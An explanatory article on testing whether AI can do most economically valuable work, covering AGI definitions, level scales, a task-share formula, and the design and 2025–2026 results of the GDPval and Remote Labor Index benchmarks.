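# Testing whether AI can do most economically valuable work: task-share measures of AGI and agent autonomy levels

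## The definition and what a test of it must fix

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability. Researchers disagree about what that ability consists of. Some definitions are based on paid work instead, and count a system as AGI once it can do enough of what people do for pay. The best-known of these is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

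One way to test such a definition is a task-share test, which lists the work people do, has an AI system attempt it, and measures the fraction the system does to a stated standard. OpenAI's definition specifies no unit, threshold or procedure, so whoever builds the test has to choose them, and two careful people can choose differently and then disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Money has been at stake in the answer. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) reported that, under OpenAI's rules in July 2024, the company's board would determine when it had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not extend to such a system.

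### The Charter's words

OpenAI's definition requires a system to be "highly autonomous" but does not specify how many human corrections such a system may need. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the ways researchers evaluate AI agents, describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance and treats it as a matter of degree. One system might draft a contract from a single instruction, while another might need a lawyer to correct it four times to produce the same contract. Each correction uses up human time that the system was meant to save.

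A test of whether AI can "outperform" humans must specify the humans it is compared with. They could be average workers in the trade, the best ones, or whichever professionals the testers hired. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The test must also fix how ties count, because a system that exactly matched professionals on every task would not have outperformed them, yet many employers would be content to use it.

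"Most" could mean just over half or nearly everything, and it could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages.

"Economically valuable work" does not settle whether manual work counts, though it sounds the firmest of the four phrases. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) guessed that OpenAI did not mean to include manual work, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. They raised two further difficulties. Some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price. Economic value also appears only when somebody uses a system, so a machine that could do a job but was barred from it by law might never count.

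METR, a group that evaluates AI models, uses a tighter definition. Its briefing *AGI* reserves the term for systems that take over "the vast majority of non-physical work" and do it as well as an expert would, even on intricate projects that last months. This definition excludes manual labour and sets a standard for quality, but it doesn't specify how large the majority must be. OpenAI's later scale also did little to clarify the definition. In 2024 the company described five tiers, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation, but as Goldman noted, AGI was not one of them.

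### Where the idea came from

The idea of testing machines on jobs predates OpenAI. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with what he called the employment test. To pass, a program would have to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the passage, in which Nilsson also proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can "acceptably" perform. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of them, and answered that humans do all of them, so human-level AI must be able to as well.

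Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs, among them paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, showed the same sample in a lecture and gave its source as America's Job Bank, a government-style job catalogue with more than 1,500 entries. Eight of the 22 jobs are plainly manual. A machine that could do nine of the other fourteen and none of the manual ones would do 41% of the jobs on the full list, but 64% if the testers left out manual work. Whether it can do "most" jobs therefore depends on whether the testers decided beforehand to count manual work.

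Nilsson later softened the test. In a refinement quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), he asks testers to establish only that machines can automate a job, whether or not anyone has automated it. One of his reasons was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. The same essay suggests testing machines with a vocational exam for each job on a fixed list of economically important ones, modelled on the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. It acknowledges that this is a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass a long list of such exams. The test in effect compares a machine with a whole workforce of specialists.

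Surveys of AI researchers use similar wording, because a question about when something will happen needs a definition of that event. For a questionnaire of 2012 and 2013, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert objected that nobody could say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later admitted that they might have done better to specify "most", and to make clear whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. The two differ because a few common occupations can employ more people than hundreds of rare ones.

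Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, deliberately made that definition stricter for a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. High-level machine intelligence now required that unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The earlier wording had been "most" and "at least as well", with no condition on cost. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the rest of the wording that respondents saw, which told them to ignore any task on which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". The cost condition matters in practice because, as AI Impacts (2014) had pointed out, if a human-level machine could be arbitrarily expensive, an employer could infer very little from its arrival about when a machine might replace a worker.

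The surveys also produced much later forecasts when they asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks, with the question of when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 122 years, compared with 45 years for all tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, with 50% dates of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Question order may account for part of it, since the occupation question followed others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The forecasts are now dated, but the gap still matters to anyone building a test, because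 experts do not treat "all the tasks" and "all the jobs" as the same milestone.

### Levels, and why they need tasks

A single threshold is not much use for describing progress, so several organisations have published level scales, which are ordered lists of named steps, each with a criterion for reaching it. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, took the published levels of driving automation as their precedent. They rate a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. For English writing, for example, the comparison includes only adults who can write English. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well, and is rated as either narrow or general.

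The performance axis has six levels. Level 0 is software without AI, and Level 1 (Emerging) is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Level 2 (Competent) reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 (Expert) at least the 90th, and Level 4 (Exceptional) at least the 99th. Level 5 (Superhuman) outperforms everyone. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. Narrow systems such as chess programs can reach the top level while general systems are still near the bottom.

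Morris and colleagues thought the Charter definition matched Level 4 better than Level 2, which they considered the best fit for many other definitions of AGI. This is a demanding reading of "outperform humans". If the phrase means beating the median professional, the bar is the 50th percentile, and a Level 2 system could count as AGI while still being two levels short of the bar Morris and colleagues had in mind.

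The scale gives names and percentiles for its levels, but it doesn't specify the tasks or put a number on "most", which OpenAI also left undefined. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standardised benchmark of tasks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) presents the levels as a first step and finds that existing tests still lack robust comparisons with human performance. A claim that a system has reached Level 3 is therefore an informed opinion until somebody picks the tasks and measures people on them.

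### Occupations, tasks and deliverables

Most builders of task-share tests for the US economy start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. An occupation is a kind of job, such as paralegal, and a task is one of the activities in it, such as preparing an affidavit. The web address that Nilsson gave for his job catalogue contains "ONetJobCode", so his list may well be related to the ones these tests use. Economists were already using task-level descriptions before the present tests existed. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, estimated each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing the text of its task descriptions with the text of AI patents.

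Besides a task description, testers need a deliverable to grade, meaning the file or files that a worker hands over as the finished result, such as the affidavit. Graders can then compare the AI's version with one that a human professional wrote, called the reference deliverable. Plenty of paid work has no deliverable. In marriage counselling, for example, the work is the session itself, not the invoice or any notes it produces.

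### A general formula

With these pieces it is possible to write down what a task-share test computes. Number the tasks on the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for each task *i* let

- *wᵢ* be its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1;
- *qᵢ* be the grade that the AI's work receives;
- *cᵢ* be what the AI's work costs, and *hᵢ* what the human's costs.

Let *b* be the acceptance bar, the lowest grade at which work counts as done, and let *k* be the largest acceptable multiple of the human cost. The score is then

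S = Σ *wᵢ* · 1[ *qᵢ* ≥ *b* and *cᵢ* ≤ *k* · *hᵢ* ]

where the bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 if either fails. In words, S adds up the weights of all the tasks that the AI does well enough and cheaply enough. The system reaches the level when S ≥ θ, where θ is the threshold, the number that stands in for "most".

The older definitions are versions of this formula with some parameters missing. The 2016 survey sets θ at 100% and *k* just below 1. Nilsson's fraction of jobs has a bar ("acceptably") but no cost limit or threshold. In its Charter, OpenAI hints at *b* and θ but leaves out *k*. Autonomy has no separate symbol. It enters the test partly through the rules about how much help the AI may have, and partly through *cᵢ*, if the testers count the hours people spend instructing and checking the AI.

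The definition therefore leaves five choices open: the task list, the weights, the bar (together with the grader who applies it), the cost limit and the threshold. To see how much each can change the result, suppose a legal assistant's job consists of five tasks, weighted by pay and graded out of 100.

| Task | Weight | AI's grade | AI cost as a multiple of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 0.25 | 70 | 0.1 |
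| Legal research | 0.30 | 55 | 0.2 |
| Keeping files in order | 0.20 | 90 | 0.05 |
| Interviewing clients | 0.15 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Preparing trial exhibits | 0.10 | 60 | 1.4 |

Set the bar at 60, require the AI to cost no more than the human (*k* = 1), and take "most" to mean half (θ = 0.5). Only drafting and filing qualify, S is 0.45, and the system falls short. Now change one thing at a time:

- Lower the bar to 50, or find a grader who is five points kinder about legal research, and S becomes 0.75.
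- Allow the AI to cost up to one and a half times as much as the human, and the trial exhibits come in, for 0.55.
- Strike client interviews from the list because they leave no file to grade, rescale the other weights, and S is 0.53.
- Weight by hours instead of pay, and if filing then counts for 0.30 and research for 0.20, S is 0.55.

Any one of these changes moves the system across the threshold, even though its abilities stay the same. If "most" means 90%, no single change is enough.

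### Four views of the evidence

People who work on the question disagree about what a test should measure, as well as about its settings. One view is that an AI system should match professionals on a sample of their real tasks. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of occupational tasks with expert graders, uses this approach. A stricter view is that the system must finish whole projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, as the Remote Labor Index requires for its freelance jobs. A third group would rather count the work that people already give to AI, using indices built from usage records. The fourth view is that economic tasks are the wrong measure and that a test of AGI should examine mental abilities directly. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this by comparing systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains.

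## View one: match professionals on sampled tasks

Economists usually measure AI's effects by who uses it, what they use it for and how much it adds to gross domestic product (GDP). These figures lag behind what the technology can do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. If AI follows the same course, a system could be capable of most paid work long before economic statistics showed it. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, therefore measure ability directly by giving AI models assignments drawn from professionals' work and asking other people in the same occupation to compare the results with a professional's.

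Direct measurement also makes results easier to interpret. Low use of AI in hospitals might mean that the models are bad at the work, that a regulator forbids it, or that hospitals haven't bought them yet. If a nurse compares a model's care plan with a person's and prefers the person's, her preference is evidence about the quality of the model's work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) adds that exam questions and coding contests, which AI developers had mostly relied on, often fall short of what people do in their everyday jobs.

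OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan told Axios, in *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), that GDPval was "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". The paper doesn't name a score that would count as AGI, but it supplies much of what the Charter left out, including a task list, a human to compare with and a rule for judging the work.

### How OpenAI built the test

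Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These sectors range from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%) and together make up about 76% of GDP. Within each sector, they ranked occupations by total pay (number of workers times average earnings) and kept the top five that were mainly digital. Retail trade yielded only four, so the list has 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

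Ranking by total pay favours large occupations as well as highly paid ones, so the list includes both customer service representatives and lawyers. Each occupation gets the same number of tasks, even though general and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort each occupation's O\*NET tasks into manual work and digital or knowledge work to decide which occupations were mainly digital. An occupation qualified if digital or knowledge tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by each task's importance, frequency and relevance. Patwardhan and colleagues show in the later conference version of the paper that counter and rental clerks only just qualified, with 64%. GPT-4o had counted explaining rental fees as digital and greeting customers as manual. Registered nurses scored 81%, which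 makes sense only if "digital" covers a lot of thinking and talking.

The people who wrote the tasks needed at least four years in the occupation, and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Drawing on their own working experience, they wrote a request, usually attached reference files, and supplied a finished deliverable. Each task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average:

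1. A generalist checked that the task met the project's rules.
2. Somebody from the occupation judged whether it was typical of the job, and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided.
3. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough.

OpenAI's models also screened each submission for problems, such as tasks that looked like they would take only five minutes. The final set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published five from each occupation, 220 in all, and the 2025 headline scores come from this public set.

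*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives examples of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. A third asks for an email answering a question about a government savings plan. Patwardhan and colleagues say an average task takes an expert seven hours, but this figure is rough. For the public tasks, they report a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5, with a range from half an hour to 100 hours.

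OpenAI recruited more experts from each occupation to grade the deliverables. A grader sees the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. The headline score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the grader rates the AI's deliverable as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI collected three attempts at each task from each model, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing a single model took about a working year of expert time.

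Graders could sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the contents. They acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Nobody knows whether these clues helped or hurt the models.

In terms of the general formula, GDPval weights all tasks equally, sets the acceptance bar at one professional's version of the work, and has no cost limit or threshold.

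### One task from request to verdict

The conference poster for *GDPval* prints one of the public tasks in full. The model has to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers incoming members a secondary membership, called the hale club, which lets them stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge team needs a written procedure for booking these stays.

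The request comes with two Word documents, one listing the steps of a reservation and the other containing screenshots of the booking software. The deliverable is a PDF that covers every step, places the screenshots where they help, carries the club's branding and works on paper and on screen. Because the first document already explains how reservations work, most of the concierge's work is turning the notes and screenshots into a guide a colleague could follow.

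The poster shows the human's PDF beside GPT-5's but doesn't show which one the grader preferred. In the test, an expert from the occupation compares the two files and records a win, a tie or a loss for the model. If the nine comparisons for this task produced three wins, two ties and four losses, the task would contribute 5/9, or 56%, to the model's win-or-tie rate and 3/9, or 33%, to its win rate.

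The task writers also created scoring rubrics, which show what they thought mattered. One public task asks an auditor to choose a sample from a spreadsheet of financial-crime risk metrics and show how they calculated its size. EvalScope's *GDPval*, the guide to a software package for running AI tests, reproduces part of the rubric. The rubric gives two points for naming the file correctly, two for a worksheet with the right title, and five for overall formatting and style. Many of these points reward presentation, which a manager would notice and an academic exam would probably ignore. The official result depends on which of the two files the expert prefers, not on these points.

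### Scores since 2025

In the first results, which OpenAI published in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 39%, and GPT-4o, from spring 2024, scored 12.5%. OpenAI designed and ran the test and used it to rank its own products, so a competitor's lead is some reassurance that the test doesn't favor them.

OpenAI made its next big gain within months, when GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham ranked GPT-5.2 Pro first at 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, lists four OpenAI models and Claude Opus 4.7 above 80%.

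| Model | Results as of | Wins | Ties | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | – | – | 12.5% |
| o3 | September 2025 | – | – | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | September 2025 | – | – | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | – | – | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 | 60% | 14% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | – | – | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | – | – | 80.3% |
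| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | – | – | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | – | 84.9% |

(The paper labels the figures for GPT-4o and o3 simply as "win rates". The same list gives GPT-5 39.0%, which all but matches the 38.8% that The Decoder reports for its wins and ties together, so they probably include ties.)

Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. With one verdict on each of 220 tasks, a score near 85% would have a margin of error of almost five points either way. Repeated grading narrows that somewhat, but it can't make up for having only 220 tasks. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than the cheaper GPT-5.5, and chance could easily explain the difference.

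The April figures appear to be the latest official ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page of September 2026, has no GDPval score. It lists other tests of professional work, such as AutomationBench, on which the model scored 41.4%. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but a test on which the previous generation already scored 85% has little room left to show improvement. Brand and Burnham noted in February that GDPval was closer to saturation than the other two economic benchmarks they reviewed. Outsiders can't easily supply the missing score, because OpenAI no longer accepts requests to grade other people's results, according to EvalScope's guide.

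Better models probably account for most of the rise from 47.6% to 84.9%, but other things may have contributed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* mentions that GPT-5.2 Thinking had new tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, so the tools may explain part of the gain between those two models. Some tasks have also become easier with time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed, including one that asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model tested in 2026 can look up what happened. Even if hindsight turned all of those tasks from losses into wins, it would account for only about five points of the 37-point rise.

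Familiarity with the test is harder to rule out. Anyone can download the 220 public tasks, and according to EvalScope the rubrics and human deliverables are public too, so later models may have been trained on them. OpenAI also reported in 2025 that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its GDPval performance would improve, and it did. A developer can therefore raise the score by training for it, and the gain might not carry over to tasks outside the set, though OpenAI's result doesn't show that the released models got their scores this way.

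### What a score of 50% means

The poster describes a win-or-tie rate of 50% as the "parity line". If a second professional, exactly as good as the first, did all the tasks and never tied, that person would win half the comparisons. A model that scores 50% is therefore roughly level with one professional's version of the work, which is different from being able to do half the tasks.

Two very different models could get that score. One might produce work so close to the professional's on every task that graders in effect chose at random. The other might be excellent at half the tasks and useless at the rest. An employer could give the first model nearly every task, but would have to work out which half to give the second. A further group of experts also judged many of GPT-5's losing entries good enough to use, so the share of tasks that a model can do acceptably may be well above its win-or-tie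 rate.

When ties count in full, parity with professionals requires a win-or-tie rate somewhat above 50%. If graders call a tie in 14% of comparisons, as they did for GPT-5.2 Pro, two equally good professionals would each win 43% outright and win or tie 57%. With the 21% of ties recorded for GPT-5.2, the figure would be about 60%. GPT-5.2 and its successors exceed this higher threshold too, but Claude Opus 4.1 fell below even 50%.

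A definition that requires a system to "outperform" people could be read as counting only wins. GPT-5.2 won exactly half its comparisons, so a rule of "more than half" would pass GPT-5.2 Pro and fail GPT-5.2, although their combined scores for wins and ties are only three points apart. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because nobody knows how high a win rate could go. Some tasks leave little room to improve on a competent human answer. For example, one correct quote for medical equipment can't be much more correct than another. The research group Epoch AI, which published their report, shows outright wins by default on its GDPval results page and offers the combined figure as an option. OpenAI's April table gives only the combined figure. If a fifth of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, it would still have won about 65% outright, so the latest scores on GDPval's tasks pass whether or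 not ties count.

The task writers had long experience and were selectively hired, so their work is probably better than the median in their occupations. Matching them would be a stronger result than reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults, the threshold for Morris and colleagues' Level 2. But each task has only one professional's version, and even good professionals sometimes work below their usual standard.

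### Where the models did well and badly

In the 2025 results, the strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Results also varied by occupation. A model could therefore be near parity overall and still be a poor substitute for people in particular jobs. The detailed breakdowns date from 2025, and the weakest areas may have changed since.

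Surprisingly, language models did worst when the deliverable was plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, against 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint slides. GPT-5's win rate on plain text was higher than Claude's but still low at 22%.

Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the file type itself may not be the cause, because the jobs and tasks that call for plain text differ from those that call for slides or spreadsheets. Alternatively, Claude may have been winning comparisons because of attractive layout, which plain text lacks. The researchers named document formatting and slide design as Claude's main strengths, and following instructions and calculating correctly as GPT-5's. If layout did help Claude win, its lead in 2025 depended partly on how many of the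 220 tasks asked for a formatted file.

Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GDPval counts a half-hour task and a 100-hour task equally, but the spread of task lengths implies that the longest quarter of the public tasks, those of ten hours or more, contains over half of the working hours in the set. Weighting by hours would therefore have lowered the 2025 models' scores.

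### Why experts preferred the human's work

Graders had to explain their choices, and Patwardhan and colleagues used an AI model to sort the explanations by type of fault. Adding up the subtypes they list in the conference version gives these shares of each model's samples:

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't follow the instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
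| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

When models failed to follow instructions, they mostly left out something the client had asked for, such as a section, a chart, or the whole file. Gemini and Grok often promised a deliverable and then didn't provide it. Factual errors were rarer, though all the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

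The table doesn't explain most of the losses. Claude's faults add up to about 15% of its samples, but it lost 52% of its comparisons. In many cases the grader may have thought the human's version was better without finding a fault that fitted any category. The sorting of faults into categories also isn't very stable. In the 2025 version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, but in the later table its failures to follow instructions outnumber its formatting errors by almost two to one.

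Some faults were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which a person would have spotted on opening the file. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its documents to images, look at them and correct any errors. The model then inspected its work visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%, and the black squares disappeared. But serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%.

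The researchers also improved the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, files and repeated steps. The new version let GPT-5 retrieve web pages and used a second copy of GPT-5 to pick the best of four attempts. These changes raised GPT-5's win rate by five points. Allowing more reasoning before the answer added up to 6.1 points for GPT-5 and 4.3 for o3. A GDPval score therefore measures a model in a particular set-up, and the set-ups in 2025 differed. OpenAI's models ran with web search and a tool for executing code, while Claude, Gemini and Grok ran through their makers' own apps because those handled files better. The apps may have caused some of the missing deliverables.

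### What the test leaves out

The researchers are fairly open about GDPval's limits. It contains no manual labour, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can do roofing or dishwashing. It also excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, a company's proprietary software or communication between people. Many of the chosen occupations involve a lot of communication. For social workers and sales managers, for example, GDPval tests the documents they produce but not their conversations.

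Each task is also fully specified, and the model gets one attempt. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a lawyer, who might have to talk to a client before deciding to write a legal brief, and who would revise it after hearing the client's comments. GDPval tests only the writing of the first draft. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the prompts so that it had to work out more of the context itself.

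Finally, 30 tasks can't represent everything people in an occupation do, and Patwardhan and colleagues call the set a limited first cut. OpenAI acknowledges that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a saturated GDPval wouldn't mean AI could take over whole digital professions. They expect workers to spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking the AI's work.

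## View two: finish whole projects a client would accept

On this view, AI has automated a piece of paid work only when it delivers everything the client ordered, to a standard the client would accept. For example, a company that commissions an animated advertisement wants a video it can publish, and a good script or opening scene is little use until somebody makes the rest. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, built the Remote Labor Index to measure how often AI meets this standard.

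Scale AI asks whether an AI agent can be the freelancer, rather than a helpful assistant on parts of the freelancer's project. The difference matters to an employer because an assistant still needs a person to divide up the work, join the pieces and notice what is missing. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) accept, based on GDPval's results, that models are close to professionals on tasks that many occupations share, such as writing and searching the web. They take this as a sign that AI could help a lot of workers, but they don't think such scores can measure whether it could finish a project from end to end.

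Arithmetic also suggests that whole projects are harder than their parts. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a system gets each one right 90% of the time, regardless of how the others went. It would score 90% on a test of the separate steps, but it would complete the whole project without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

Mazeika and colleagues add an argument about jobs that don't exist yet. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they moved on to. An AI system that could do all of today's remote work, without narrow training for it, would probably have enough general ability to do new kinds of work as they appeared. That partly answers Nilsson's worry that a fixed list of jobs goes out of date.

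SWE-Lancer (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already tested language models on real freelance software jobs, scoring them by how much of $1 million they could earn. Patwardhan, who later led the GDPval paper, also worked on it. A score in dollars is appealing because a client has already put a price on each job, but SWE-Lancer covered only software, where models were already relatively good.

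### How the researchers built the index

Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that needed physical labour, contact with the client or a long wait for results, along with some kinds of writing that AI could already do. They then advertised in the remaining categories and recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork.

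The researchers paid these freelancers an average of $41 per project for copies of work they had already done. This produced 550 projects, many of which failed later checks. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, and 207 of those projects came from the advertisements. Most of the others are digital work that the researchers found online and used with the makers' permission. The largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture.

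Each project consists of a brief, the input files, and the deliverable that the professional produced. In one of the ten published projects, the client wants a new bathroom and a furniture plan for the surrounding apartment. The freelancer has to supply three bathroom designs, with at least three views of each, and six furniture layouts. The chosen layout then needs separate plans for the lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet installation. According to Brand and Burnham, this took the freelancer 22 hours. By comparison, GDPval's task for a golf-club concierge was to turn some notes and screenshots into one PDF.

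The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. The mean matches that of 275 Upwork jobs the researchers sampled as a check. The average price was $632.60, the median $200, and the highest $22,500. Freelancers reported these figures themselves, and some prices are estimates of the cost of remaking the work. The researchers have hours for 84% of the projects and prices for 95%.

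Of the 240 projects, 230 are private, so it is much harder for a developer to train on this test than on GDPval's 220 public tasks.

### What counts as finished

Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, compares the AI's files with the professional's, and decides whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional left out something minor, the AI may leave it out too. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that the AI completes to this standard. In the general formula, every project has the same weight, the acceptance bar combines parity with a professional and approval by a client, and there is no cost limit or threshold.

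The same verdicts also give a score in dollars earned, which weights each project by its price. In October 2025 the best agent was Manus, a commercial product. It completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because its successes were mostly on cheap projects. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 (four against five) but earned more ($1,180 against $858). A few large commissions can dominate this measure. A system that finished only the $22,500 project would earn 16% of the money with an automation rate of 0.4%.

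When nearly every attempt fails, neither score does much to show which system is better. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate Elo scores, a rating method from chess. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables for the same project and choose the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both are acceptable. The researchers fix the human professionals' score at 1,000 and scale the rest so that a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds that evaluators prefer the higher-rated system's work. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, both far below the professionals. The gap between the two means evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 1.8 times as often as Gemini's.

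### The engagement ring

One client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular, and wants to see it with a marquise cut, a long oval with pointed ends. The freelancer receives a photo of the ring and a table of its specifications, and must deliver an updated 3D model and photorealistic images of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

In 2025, one agent attempted what appears to be the same commission. According to Scale AI, it ignored the client's file and generated two pictures of new rings, which didn't match each other.

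The ring is also an example in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a summer 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety. By then GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 each produced a 3D model of the ring as well as images. The Center thought Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI attempts, but still unprofessional up close. The prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded. The Center says a client would not have accepted the ring as finished work.

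Testing the whole project can expose faults that don't show in a single picture. In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image of the new bathroom, but made it with an image generator. The 3D design that the image was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

### Why the agents failed in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault. One deliverable could have several.

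| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

A person would have caught many of these faults by opening the files. The researchers attributed many failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially when doing so required looking around a building or playing a game.

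The few successes included creating sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, making advertisements, and coding interactive charts. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at making something new from a simple prompt, but bad at editing existing material or following precise instructions with many steps, both of which the ring required.

These shares describe agents that completed at most 2.5% of the projects, so they may not reflect how the much stronger systems of late 2026 fail.

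### From six projects to about a hundred

The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, and the counts show how little the early scores rested on.

| System | Results as of | Automation rate | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
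| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
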